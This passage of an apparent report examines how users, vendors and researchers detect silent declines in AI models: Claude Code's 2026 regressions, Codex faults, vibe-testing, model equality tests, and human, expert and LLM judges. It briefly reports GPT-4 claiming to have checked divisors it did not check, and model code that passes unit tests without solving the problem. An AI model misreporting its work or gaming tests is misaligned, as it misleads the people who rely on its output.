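| Old reasoning deleted after an hour's pause, but by mistake on every later turn as well | March 26 to April 10 | Passed code reviews and automated tests | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools |
| Instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and usually at most 100 in a final answer | April 16 to April 20 | Several weeks without a regression | Worse code |

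Anthropic's tests had shown that lower effort made the model perform slightly worse, but the company judged that faster answers were worth the loss. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the decision after a month.

The instruction about length is a clearer case of tests missing a loss. Anthropic tested it for several weeks, found no regression and released it along with a new model, Opus 4.7. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The earlier tests had measured the wrong things or too few things, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction. Anthropic does not say how many tasks that evaluation contains, so outsiders can't judge how precise the 3% is.

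Anthropic's staff use Claude Code, but at first they did not reproduce the faults either. Many of them used versions for testing new features instead of the public one. An experiment that ran only inside the company made the deletion bug harder to reproduce, and a separate change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested public versions. The bug also occurred only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and Anthropic took over a week to find the cause. Such idle sessions were rare for Anthropic's testers but ordinary for Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools. He had eleven of them open when he read the report, and he estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones.

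Anthropic published its explanation on April 23, seven weeks after the first change. It credited the users who had reported problems through the feedback command or posted examples that others could reproduce. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had at first implied that nothing was wrong, and that some customers said they felt "gaslit". The article also cites Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, whose team measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. That is far more than the 3% in Anthropic's evaluation, but the figures aren't directly comparable because Kennedy's team tracked defects, security problems and unfinished tasks, while Anthropic's evaluation isolated a single instruction.

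The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, an AI executive at the chip maker AMD. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, she analysed 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from reading files before changing them to editing straight away. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, posted by benvanik with the same counts, blames an update that hid the model's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts as bcherny, replied that the update changed only the display, not the reasoning itself. He confirmed that the default effort had been lowered, and added that the model had been setting its own reasoning length since February 9, a change that Anthropic's later report does not list among the causes. Claude Code had got worse, as the complaint said,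 but probably for a different reason than the one it gave.

InfoQ also describes a complaint that Anthropic's report does not address. Reddit users said that Claude Code passed parts of their work to Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, more often than they expected, and that they could see this only in the detailed logs. Daily use can reveal a fault only if somebody reads the output. One of the users pointed out that a person who sees a poor result can correct it at once, but in an automated process the damage may stay hidden until three tasks later.

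### Why daily use can reveal more

Someone who has used a model for months remembers how it used to handle the same kind of work, while a benchmark provides that baseline only if someone ran it before the change. But memory is unreliable. The text that benvanik posted treats January as the month when Claude Code worked properly, yet Claude had deleted the January logs that held most of the work, leaving only summaries. The text also dates the start of the decline to February, before any of the three changes that Anthropic acknowledged. Either the February change to the model's reasoning had already made Claude Code worse, or January was worse than remembered.

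Daily work also involves long sessions, while many benchmarks ask one question at a time. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports on 30 dialogues of 100 turns each with GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. The model lost most of its accuracy early in the dialogues, but a measure of how consistent its replies were fell only from 0.79 to 0.64, mostly much later. Between turns 6 and 15, accuracy halved while the replies became more consistent. The replies still read coherently, so a program that watches for incoherent text would have missed the failure. A user who knew what the answers should be would have been more likely to notice it, though the experiment did not test this.

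Real files and computers bring in conditions that a test's author may never have thought of. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch describes a fault that entered Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, on October 1, 2025. Programs that Codex started did not receive the same settings as programs the user started directly. The fault occurred only in public releases and only on computers set up in certain ways, and it produced no clear error message. By Fitch's account, he reported it, with a way to reproduce it, on January 8, 2026, more than three months later.

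Users also judge a model by criteria that a general benchmark is unlikely to score. A translator may care whether the model keeps to a client's glossary, and a programmer may care whether it leaves unrelated files alone.

### How users test models for themselves

In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) studied "vibe-testing", which means trying a model on one's own tasks and judging the answers by one's own standards. They surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all of whom were AI specialists or other technical workers. Of the volunteers, 92% used AI tools daily, 82% had vibe-tested a model, and 86% had used a model that felt significantly different from what they expected from its benchmark scores. Their most common methods were trying tasks from their own work and comparing two models' answers side by side. When judging answers, 92% considered correctness, 59% considered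 clarity and 41% considered how well the answer fit into their work.

The researchers also collected 40 public comparisons of models from blogs, forums, news articles and video reviews. Language models extracted the individual tests from these, and the researchers checked and corrected the results. From both sources they concluded that vibe-testers adapt two things:

- *The input*, or what they ask. This includes the type and difficulty of the task, its real-world setting, how much they leave unsaid, how tight the constraints are and what reference material they supply.
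- *The output*, or how they judge the answer. This includes correctness, clarity, tone, reliability, the effort of reading it and how well it fits their work.

To test whether these choices matter, Itzhak and colleagues built an automatic version. A language model turns a short description of a user, such as a beginner learning Python, into a profile of preferences. It then rewrites benchmark problems as that user might pose them, and two models answer each one. If only one answer passes the benchmark's tests, the model that wrote it wins. Otherwise, LLM judges compare the answers on each criterion from the user's point of view, with the criteria weighted by the user's priorities.

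They ran this on programming problems with four invented users. The table gives the percentage of comparisons on one benchmark that the stronger model won, first with the original problems and then with the rewritten ones:

| Stronger and weaker model | Beginner | Intermediate | AI researcher | Advanced developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B | 3 → 77 | 1 → 55 | 8 → 43 | 91 → 58 |
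| Gemini 3 Pro and Gemma-3-4B | 48 → 93 | 53 → 90 | 48 → 97 | 66 → 70 |
| Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-14B | 54 → 54 | 62 → 67 | 53 → 62 | 38 → 54 |

On the original problems, the judges nearly always preferred the small GPT-OSS-20B to GPT-5.1 for a beginner. The researchers' reading of the answers suggests this was because GPT-5.1 tended to give a short solution, while the smaller model explained its code like a tutor. When the problem made clear that a beginner was asking, GPT-5.1 won 77% of the time. Neutral rewording had little effect, so the change came from the information about the user or from the extra constraints and length that came with it. For the advanced developer, however, GPT-5.1's lead over GPT-OSS-20B shrank from 91% to 58%.

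A company that compares a smaller model with its reference model on benchmark questions may thus get the opposite answer from its users. It is uncertain how often that happens, because no real users took part in these comparisons. Six graduate students checked 32 of the judges' verdicts and agreed well with the judges on the original problems, but the check was inconclusive on the rewritten problems, which produced the shift. The experiment also covers only short programming tasks without follow-up questions. It shows that the wording of the task and the reader's criteria can change which model wins, but it doesn't test whether vibe-testers would notice damage from compression.

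### False alarms

Anthropic confirmed in August 2025 that Opus 4.1 had been giving worse answers for 56.5 hours. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, found this notable because complaints that a model has got worse often turn out to be unfounded. Chance alone produces many of them. Suppose a model's failure rate stays at one task in ten. A user who gives it ten tasks a day will see three or more failures on about 7% of days. Among a thousand such users, about 70 will have a day that bad on any given date, and some will say so online. That is why Anthropic could not distinguish the first reports of real faults from the usual complaints.

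Users also notice real declines that come partly from changes in how they work. In autumn 2025, OpenAI spent a week investigating complaints about Codex. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that the team found no single large fault that explained a steady decline. It did find that people were connecting Codex to more outside tools. More sessions were also running so long that Codex had to replace the conversation with a summary, and OpenAI's evaluations confirmed that results got worse with each summary.

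The Codex team also found several small faults, including slightly worse performance on some older hardware and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Before the investigation, the team had not noticed a problem in its own use or in its main product statistics. The investigation also missed the fault that Fitch later reported, which had been in the public version for a month. So a company's failure to find a cause is weak evidence that users are imagining the problem.

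The best-known dispute of this kind began in July 2023, when many users were convinced that GPT-4 had got worse. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on four kinds of task and reported large changes. GPT-4 had apparently become much worse at recognising prime numbers and at writing code that ran as given. Many readers took this as proof that they had been right about the decline.

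*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) found that all 500 numbers in the prime-number test were prime. A model could therefore score 100% by always answering "prime", or 0% by always answering "not prime", without being able to do the task in either case. When Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 numbers that were not prime, the March version of GPT-4 called nearly every number prime, and the June version called nearly every number composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. All four versions did the task badly. One answer that Chen, Zaharia and Zou printed shows the March version of GPT-4 reaching the right answer without doing the work. It divided 19,997 by the primes up to 41, then claimed to have checked every odd number up to the square root, which is about 141.

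The coding result had a similar weakness. The June version put extra text around its code, and the researchers counted an answer as a success only if all of it ran as a program. They did not check whether the code was correct. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that nothing in the paper showed a loss of capability. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou himself said it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

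But Narayanan and Kapoor did not dismiss the users. People build prompts and software around a model's behaviour, so a change in that behaviour can break both. A program that passes GPT-4's answer straight to a compiler will fail if the answer now begins with a friendly sentence, even if the code is correct. The user has then found a real regression, though a new prompt or a few lines of code may fix it.

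People may judge a model more harshly over time even when the model hasn't changed. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and can pick the better one, call a tie or say that both are bad. The study used 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions were fixed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. This share rose in all fourteen pairs that had many votes both early and late in the period, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

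A change in who was voting can't explain all of this, because the same voters also became harsher. Harder prompts didn't seem to be the main cause either. The rise was still 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts, but the data contained no prompt text, so the researchers had to rely on difficulty labels. Their best explanation is that better models raised people's standards. The voters were members of the public with no required expertise, and nobody has shown that a pharmacist's or a lawyer's standards change in the same way.

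The choice between two answers was much steadier. Among votes that favored one answer over the other, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. Chen and colleagues also removed most of the drift by measuring against other unchanged models, which cut the average rise for the models they examined from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Users' judgments of whether an answer is good enough can therefore change from month to month even when the model has not. A user who suspects a regression would do better to compare the old and new answers side by side and judge whether the new one is worse.

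### Checking a suspicion

The simplest way to check whether a model has got worse is to save some requests while it works well, together with the files, settings and answers, and run them again when something seems wrong. One rerun proves little. Suppose a model used to succeed on a saved request in 9 runs out of 10 and now succeeds in 6 out of 10. If nothing had changed, a drop at least that large would still occur about 15% of the time. With 20 runs each time and the same success rates (18 and then 12 successes), the probability falls to about 3%.

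If the vendor still offers a dated version from before the suspected change, or if the weights are public, the user can run the old and current versions on the same day. This also keeps the user's rising standards from distorting the comparison, since the same person judges both sets of answers at once. A planned expert review makes the same comparison more thoroughly.

Rerunning requests works if someone can say which answers are right. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a check that doesn't need to know. It tests whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model with the same settings. The user sends about 25 prompts ten times each to the model under suspicion, and does the same with a trusted copy or uses answers saved earlier. A program then compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same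 token. From these counts it computes a distance:

distance = average matches within set A + average matches within set B − 2 × average matches between A and B

Suppose answers from the trusted copy match each other in 12 of 50 positions on average, answers from the suspected model match each other in 14, and answers from different sets match in 9. The distance is 12 + 14 − (2 × 9) = 8. If both sets came from the same source, the three averages would be about equal and the distance would be about zero. To check whether 8 could be due to chance, the program pools the answers, then repeatedly splits them at random into two sets and recomputes the distance. If hardly any random splits give a distance of 8 or more, the sources probably differ.

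In simulations with models that the researchers had quantized or otherwise altered, this test detected a median of 77.4% of the changes with ten answers per prompt. They then tried it on companies that sell access to Meta's Llama models, which the researchers could run themselves for comparison because Meta publishes the weights. In summer 2024 they tested 31 services from nine companies, at less than a dollar per test, and 11 of the services gave answers that differed from those of Meta's weights. The 11 included all of Perplexity's services but none from Together AI, a company that Liang co-founded, as the paper discloses.

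A host may fail the test because it quantized the model, changed a setting or made a mistake, and the result doesn't show which. A failure also doesn't mean that the answers are worse. On a programming benchmark, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between the distance and the difference in accuracy (R² = 0.39, so one accounted for about 39% of the variation in the other).

Later work found the test less dependable for smaller models. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that it detected quantization in smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually in about 5% of cases, no better than the false-alarm rate such tests commonly allow. Differences in serving software could also make two copies of the same model look different. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compared three methods on three models with 3 to 9 billion parameters.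 For two of the models, none of the methods reliably recognised the 8-bit version. This is less worrying because the 8-bit method that Dutta and colleagues tested flipped hardly any answers, but a user still can't rely on such a test to verify that a host runs the full-precision model.

Some hosts also report the probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest tokens, which carry more information than the text alone. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) proposes tracking them for a single token after a single prompt. Quantization and further training usually alter all of a model's weights, so even one token's probabilities should shift. The method has to allow for small variations in the probabilities between identical requests. Like the comparison of answers, it detects a change without identifying the cause. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) aims for low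 cost as well as accuracy, since a user who wants to catch a silent change has to keep testing. Different measures can also give different results for which host has moved furthest from its earlier behaviour, as *Ventor-QTest* (2026) found with two of its own.

All of these methods test the model through the host's developer interface, the API. Anthropic's API worked normally throughout March and April 2026, while Claude Code users were getting worse results from the same models, so a test through the API would have found nothing. To catch the deletion bug, someone would have had to save a long session in Claude Code, leave it for over an hour and then continue working in it.

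## Do human judges find more damage than automatic scores do?

Comparing two sets of answers can show that a model has changed, but someone still has to judge whether the answers got worse. The most direct evidence that people notice damage automatic scores miss comes from Marchisio and colleagues, who had people compare a large model's answers with those of compressed versions. People found much more damage than the benchmarks showed. However, an LLM judge given the same answers found about as much damage as the people did, so the choice of prompts probably explains most of the difference.

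In studies of translation, health advice and programming, experts caught problems that crowd workers, LLM judges and automatic code tests missed. But these experts did not compare compressed models with their originals.

### The experiment on Command R+

Marchisio and colleagues at the AI company Cohere ran their human evaluation on Cohere's Command R+, a model with 103 billion parameters. People compared the 16-bit original with two 8-bit versions and one 4-bit version. The 4-bit version used GPTQ with a separate scale for each group of weights, a more careful method than the crude quantization one can do by hand.

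The main test used 150 internal prompts that the company designed to be more complex than public benchmarks. Translators turned the English prompts into French, Spanish, Japanese and Korean. A second test used 150 easier prompts from a public collection, Aya Dolly-200. For each prompt, a native-level speaker saw the two models' answers in shuffled order, rated both and stated a strong preference, a weak preference or a tie. The researchers encouraged judges to avoid ties.

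For the 4-bit version in Japanese, scores on automatic tests fell by an average of 1.7%, while human judges reported a 16.0% drop on the hard prompts. For French, the drops were 0.3% and 16.6%. Marchisio and colleagues conclude that automatic metrics "severely underestimate" the damage from quantization.

It would be a mistake to read this as people finding nine times as much damage in Japanese, because the two percentages measure different things. The 1.7% is an average of the changes in six scores:

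| Automatic test in Japanese | Change at 4 bits |
|---|---|
| School mathematics | −7.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions on academic subjects | −2.5% |
| Translation from English | +2.6% |
| Translation into English | −0.7% |
| Answering a Japanese prompt in Japanese | −1.2% |
| Answering an English prompt in Japanese when asked to | −0.3% |

The automatic tests did find a sizeable loss in mathematics, but averaging it with the other scores made it look small. Without mathematics, the average drop would have been 0.4%.

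The 16.0% comes from the compressed model's win rate. Two equally good models should each win half the time, so the researchers computed

relative change = (win rate − 50) / 50

The compressed model's win rate in Japanese was 42%, which is 8 points below an even 50%, or −8 / 50 = −16% in relative terms. It lost 58 of every 100 comparisons, 16 more than it won.

Benchmark results can go on the same scale as the human judgments if a question that only one model answers correctly counts as a win for that model and every other question counts as a tie. Losses minus wins per 100 questions then equals the fall in accuracy in percentage points. Accuracy fell from 63.0% to 58.0% in Japanese mathematics, a difference of 5, and from 64.4% to 62.8% on the multiple-choice questions, a difference of 1.6. The human result of 16 is still larger, at about three times the loss in mathematics.

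It is also imprecise, because a 42% win rate on 150 prompts has a 95% interval of roughly 34 to 50%. The compressed model could therefore have anywhere from 0 to 32 more losses than wins per 100 comparisons, a range that includes the 5 from the mathematics test. On the easier prompts, Japanese judges slightly preferred the compressed model, which won 51.3% of the time.

The 8-bit results also indicate how much chance affects these figures. Dutta and colleagues found that storing only the weights at 8 bits flipped hardly any answers, so a version of Command R+ made that way should be almost as good as the original. Yet Korean judges marked it down by 12.0% on the hard prompts, while Japanese judges marked it up by 7.4% on the hard prompts and 12.0% on the easier ones. Differences this large are probably mostly noise, and the 16.0% for the 4-bit version in Japanese is only a little larger.

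The average over languages is stronger evidence. On the hard prompts, the 4-bit version won 44.8% of about 600 comparisons in French, Spanish, Japanese and Korean, with a 95% interval of roughly 41 to 49%. The true interval is probably somewhat wider, because all four languages used translations of the same 150 prompts. English judges, who are not included in this average, also preferred the original, by 7.4%. So people very likely did see real damage, though its size can't be estimated precisely from any single language.

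### Harder prompts or human judgement?

The people and the benchmarks differed in two respects. People judged instead of a scoring program, and they judged answers to complex, open-ended prompts instead of school mathematics or multiple-choice questions. To separate the two, one needs an automatic score for the same answers that the people read. Marchisio and colleagues provide one, because they gave the same pairs to GPT-4 as an LLM judge. These are the relative changes for the 4-bit version:

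| Language | People, hard prompts | GPT-4, hard prompts | People, easier prompts | GPT-4, easier prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | −16.6% | −10.5% | −9.4% | −7.4% |
| Spanish | −4.6% | −16.6% | −1.4% | −4.0% |
| Japanese | −16.0% | −15.3% | +2.6% | −15.3% |
| Korean | −4.6% | −5.8% | −8.0% | −11.3% |
| Average | −10.5% | −12.1% | −4.1% | −9.5% |

On the hard prompts, scores dropped by an average of 12.1% with GPT-4 as the judge and 10.5% with human judges, a difference well within chance. For Japanese, the language of the headline, the drops were 15.3% with GPT-4 and 16.0% with human judges. A company that had used these prompts with an LLM judge alone would have reached about the same conclusion about the 4-bit version. Most of the gap between 1.7% and 16.0% therefore seems to come from the prompts and how the answers were scored, and little of it from using human judges.

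The prompts matter partly because of their difficulty. Human judges reported an average drop more than twice as large on the hard prompts as on the easier ones. Chance may also have contributed to this difference, since Korean and English judges reported larger drops on the easier prompts.

The format also matters because judges have to pick a winner. If two answers to a mathematics question are both correct, a benchmark scores them equally, but a judge may choose the one with the clearer explanation or more natural phrasing. The 4-bit model could therefore lose many comparisons narrowly while giving few unusable answers. A win rate doesn't show how large the differences are, and the researchers based theirs on the preferences alone, not on the five-point ratings.

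The close averages also don't show that GPT-4 can replace human judges. GPT-4 and people could prefer different answers and still produce similar win rates, and in some languages their results were far apart. GPT-4's judgments showed more damage than people's in Spanish and less in French. On the easier Japanese prompts, people slightly preferred the compressed model, while GPT-4 marked it down by 15.3%. With 150 prompts per language, these differences could reflect chance or real disagreement.

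Marchisio and colleagues used a reward model, a model that predicts how people would score answers, as another automatic judge. Its scores on the hard prompts fell by 7.7% on average but did not fall in Japanese. Whether the 4-bit version appears worse at Japanese therefore depends on which automatic judge is used.

The paper's introduction can mislead readers about how the judges compare, because it lists results from three different models together. It reports drops of 13.1% in mathematics, 10.5% according to people and 25.9% according to the LLM judge, GPT-4. These figures don't show that GPT-4 found more than twice as much damage as people did, since the 25.9% is for a cruder 4-bit version of Command R+ that people never judged. The mathematics result is for a smaller model with 35 billion parameters.

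The judges in this experiment were native-level speakers, not domain experts, so the experiment did not measure how much damage a physician, lawyer or professional translator would have found in the same model. Studies of other models that varied the judges' expertise give some idea of how the results might change with expert judges.

### Automatic metrics that disagree about 4-bit translation

Automatic scores can also contradict one another. In *Quantize, Qualify, Rerank* (2026), Gowda compressed Google's Gemma-3-12B for a competition at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). The model had to translate from Czech to German, from English to Chinese and from English to Egyptian Arabic. Gowda scored the compressed and original models' translations of a development set of 1,121 text segments with eight learned metrics and ChrF2. Learned metrics are models trained to predict how good a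 translation is, while ChrF2 compares short strings of characters with those in a human translation.

Gowda used a paired bootstrap to test how consistently each metric favored one model. A program draws 1,121 segments at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and checks which model has the better average score on them. It does this 4,000 times. The original model scores consistently higher on a metric if it wins nearly all the draws, while winning about half means the metric shows no clear difference between the two models.

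The table shows how often the original beat three 4-bit versions. The first two have the same 4-bit weights but store intermediate values at 16 or 8 bits. The last uses a different 4-bit format, NF4, and ran on different software.

| Metric | 4-bit, 16-bit intermediates | 4-bit, 8-bit intermediates | NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24-XXL, with a human translation | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ChrF2, averaged over segments | 100% | 100% | 100% |
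| CometKiwi-XXL | 98.2% | 56.0% | 99.4% |
| CometKiwi22 | 73.0% | 10.7% | 81.7% |
| COMET22 | 58.7% | 89.0% | 48.1% |
| BLEURT20 | 60.2% | 39.8% | 4.9% |
| Cometoid | 41.4% | 6.6% | 44.8% |
| XCOMET-XL | 35.3% | 53.2% | 10.1% |

From the same translations, a tester who used only MetricX would conclude that all three versions were worse than the original, while one who used only BLEURT20 would conclude that the NF4 version was probably better. COMET22 did not clearly show whether any of the three was better or worse than the original. Marie and Fujita used a metric from the same family as COMET22 on 55 languages, so their finding that 4-bit translation lost little in every language may depend partly on their metric.

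Gowda trusted MetricX most because it was among the metrics that best matched professional judgements of translation quality in WMT's 2024 comparison. ChrF2 ranked much lower in that comparison but led to the same conclusion as MetricX on all three versions. A consistent difference can also be very small. In the main results, the average MetricX error score was 5.49 for the original, 5.72 for the 4-bit version with 16-bit intermediates, and 5.57 for the one with 8-bit intermediates. No human judges read these translations, and Gowda explicitly does not claim that a reader would notice the difference.

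### Professional translators and crowd workers

Metrics are only as trustworthy as the human judgements that researchers check them against, and those judgements depend on who the judges are. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues had different groups rate the same translations of news articles, which came from human translators and leading entries to the 2020 WMT competition. The entries were dedicated translation systems, not modern language models, and the study did not cover compression.

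Crowd workers and professional translators rated the translations on the same scale from 0 (no meaning preserved) to 6 (perfect meaning and grammar), with the source text and the rest of the document in view. All the raters were native speakers of the language they judged. A separate group of six professionals marked individual errors instead. They labelled each one as major or minor, and a major error usually cost 5 points and a minor one 1. A segment with one major error and two minor ones would thus score 7, and lower scores are better. The table shows some of the results from English to German:

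| Translation | Crowd workers (0–6) | Professionals (0–6) | Error points per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation B | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.75 |
| Human translation A | 5.20 | 4.90 | 0.91 |
| Human paraphrase | 5.04 | 4.32 | 1.41 |
| Best machine translation | 5.11 | 3.95 | 2.02 |
| Worst machine translation | 4.85 | 3.32 | 2.99 |

The crowd workers saw little difference between any of these translations. They rated the best machine translation only 0.20 points below the best human one, while the professionals rated it 1.21 points below. Both groups used the same scale, so the type of rater is the most likely explanation, although each segment received three professional ratings and only one crowd rating.

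Crowd workers can underrate a translation that is correct but not literal. The human paraphrase was one such translation, which linguists made by rewording an existing one as much as possible. Crowd workers rated two machine translations above it, but professionals rated it above all the machine translations. Freitag and colleagues suspect that crowd workers prefer literal translations because these are easier to check against the source.

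The crowd workers ranked a machine translation first among ten Chinese-to-English translations and one of the two human translations seventh. The professionals ranked both human translations at the top and that machine translation seventh.

The professionals' error marks suggest why fluent readers might miss problems. In English-to-German translation, the machine output had about twice as many error points for fluency as the human translations, but more than three times as many for accuracy. Most of the major errors were mistranslated words and phrases. A reader who focuses mainly on how natural the German sounds will miss some of these. Freitag and colleagues also cite Castilho and colleagues (2017), who found that crowd workers accept subtle translation errors more readily than professionals do.

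It is hard to say in general that people find more than automatic scores do. Most automatic metrics agreed better with the professionals' error marks than the competition's own human ratings did. For Chinese to English, those ratings came from crowd workers, who compared the output with a human translation rather than the Chinese source. For English to German, however, they came from a mix of researchers and translators, so a lack of expertise can't be the whole explanation. The rating method and how many ratings pass quality control also matter.

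If compression makes a translation model use the wrong word more often but leaves its sentences grammatical, professionals would probably see a larger loss than crowd workers would. The study makes this plausible but did not test it. It also does not show that a metric will always do better than crowd workers. The metrics in Gowda's experiment are newer than those of 2020, and they still gave conflicting results on small differences.

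### LLM judges, dietitians and psychologists

GPT-4 matched native speakers' average verdict on Command R+, but matching domain experts may be harder. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) recruited ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists for *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*. They wrote 25 requests for each field, on subjects such as diabetes, food allergies, depression and post-traumatic stress. GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5-turbo answered each request, and the experts chose the better answer without knowing which model had written it. GPT-4 then judged the same pairs.

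Because each judge had to choose between two answers, tossing a coin would give about 50% agreement. The actual figures were as follows:

| | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and the experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4, told to act as an expert, and the experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |

The experts did not always agree with one another either, so 100% is not a realistic target. GPT-4 still fell 11 or 12 percentage points short of the experts' agreement with each other. Telling it to act as a dietitian or psychologist raised the figures by 4 points, or one request in 25. The paper's abstract gives only these higher figures.

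With so few requests, the results are uncertain. An agreement of 64% on 25 items has a 95% interval of roughly 45 to 83%, which includes both the 50% expected from a coin toss and the level of agreement among the dietitians. The experts also answered more specific questions, such as which answer was clearer or more accurate, but each category had only about ten of these questions in each field. In mental health, GPT-4 agreed with the psychologists on clarity 70% of the time, but only 40% of the time when told to act as one of them, a difference of about three questions.

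The experts' written explanations are more informative than the percentages. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told the person what they probably had based on a few unspecific symptoms. A dietitian objected that an answer about a ketogenic diet did not stress the dangers for someone with diabetes. Szymanski and colleagues report that GPT-4 often missed such problems and focused on whether an answer followed the request. It also tended to equate clarity with detail, while the experts preferred shorter answers in plain language. Some psychologists worried that too much information would overwhelm a client.

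GPT-4 wrote each explanation after it had chosen, so the text may not reflect what led to the choice. Even so, an organisation that relies on GPT-4's judgements could miss an error that a dietitian would consider dangerous. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a newer judge may do better. A tester can calibrate an LLM judge before relying on it, as Kaplan did for a study of faster ways to run models.

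The answers came from GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, which belong to different generations, rather than from a compressed model and its original. The differences between these two models may be easier to see than those between a 4-bit model and its 16-bit version. If so, an LLM judge and experts could agree even less about a compressed model. But compression may also cause obvious failures, such as broken formatting, on which they would easily agree.

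### Code that passes its tests

Unit tests score software automatically, without relying on anyone's taste, by running a piece of code and checking that it produces the right result. But code that passes may still be unsuitable for its project. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, examined this in its *Research Update* (2025) using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's large models. On 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, the model passed the maintainers' test cases 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

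METR then checked whether a project could use the code without changes. The code often worked but lacked adequate tests, broke the project's formatting rules or was hard to maintain. But METR's own staff did this review, and 18 tasks are too few for a precise estimate.

A larger study followed, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code that maintainers can accept ("merge") or send back. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from such projects, with unit tests that score each solution. Four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed 296 changes by five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a change.

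The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treated this as a measure of how strict or inconsistent the reviews were, and divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. Suppose that out of 100 changes by a model, 60 pass the unit tests and maintainers would accept 24. The adjustment raises the acceptance rate to 24% / 0.68 = 35%, which reduces the gap between the two rates from 36 percentage points to 25.

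The average gap was 34.9 points before the adjustment for strictness and 24.2 points after it. Even after the adjustment, roughly half of the changes that passed the unit tests would not have been merged. There was a gap in all three projects, ranging from 18.3 points in scikit-learn to 43.1 in pytest.

Maintainers rejected some changes over style or the project's conventions. They rejected others because the changes did not solve the problem or broke other code, even though they had passed every test. Users of the software could run into these latter faults.

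The study's design made maintainers likely to find more failures than the tests did. With few exceptions, maintainers saw only changes that had already passed the tests, and METR assumed that they would have rejected all the others. To check this, METR had them review 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems. The tests had rejected a valid solution for only one of those problems. But the 31 changes were not a random sample, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that unit tests can be too strict. Developers often write them to check one particular solution, so the tests may reject another that works just as well.

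The maintainers also could not run the project's usual automatic checks, and the models could not revise their code after criticism, as human programmers normally can. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Better instructions or a round of feedback might have fixed many of the problems, and models released since Claude Sonnet 4.5 may do better.

The maintainers in the study also found a larger relative difference between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 than the unit tests showed. The two models passed the tests almost equally often, with 61 and 63 passing changes, but GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality. METR also estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it would complete half the time. This was 39 minutes for GPT-5 and 50 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 based on the unit tests, but 2 minutes and 8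 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. These estimates are rough because most of the tasks were of similar length.

Maintainers can also notice improvements that barely change test scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only three more passing changes than the earlier Claude Opus 4, and most of its progress was in code quality. A team that replaces one model with another could gain or lose code quality while its test scores stay almost the same.

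## How should experts test a smaller model before it replaces a larger one?

Suppose a hospital uses a large hosted model to draft discharge summaries, the letters that inform a patient's next doctor about the hospital stay and the care needed now. A physician edits and signs each draft. The hospital wants to switch to a 4-bit model on its own servers to keep patient records on site. The hospital and its figures are invented, but the methods come mostly from published studies, none of which carried out the whole procedure.

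Automatic scores might encourage the hospital. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for MIMIC-IV Clinical Note Summarization* compared 16 models on hospital notes, and some with 8 or 9 billion parameters often did about as well as much larger ones. But in *DischargeSim* (2025), a language model played a patient who had only the summary, and it answered 83% of comprehension questions correctly with GPT-5-mini's summaries but only 63 to 64% with those from models such as Llama 3.2 1B. None of these figures measures whether the hospital's physicians could safely sign the drafts.

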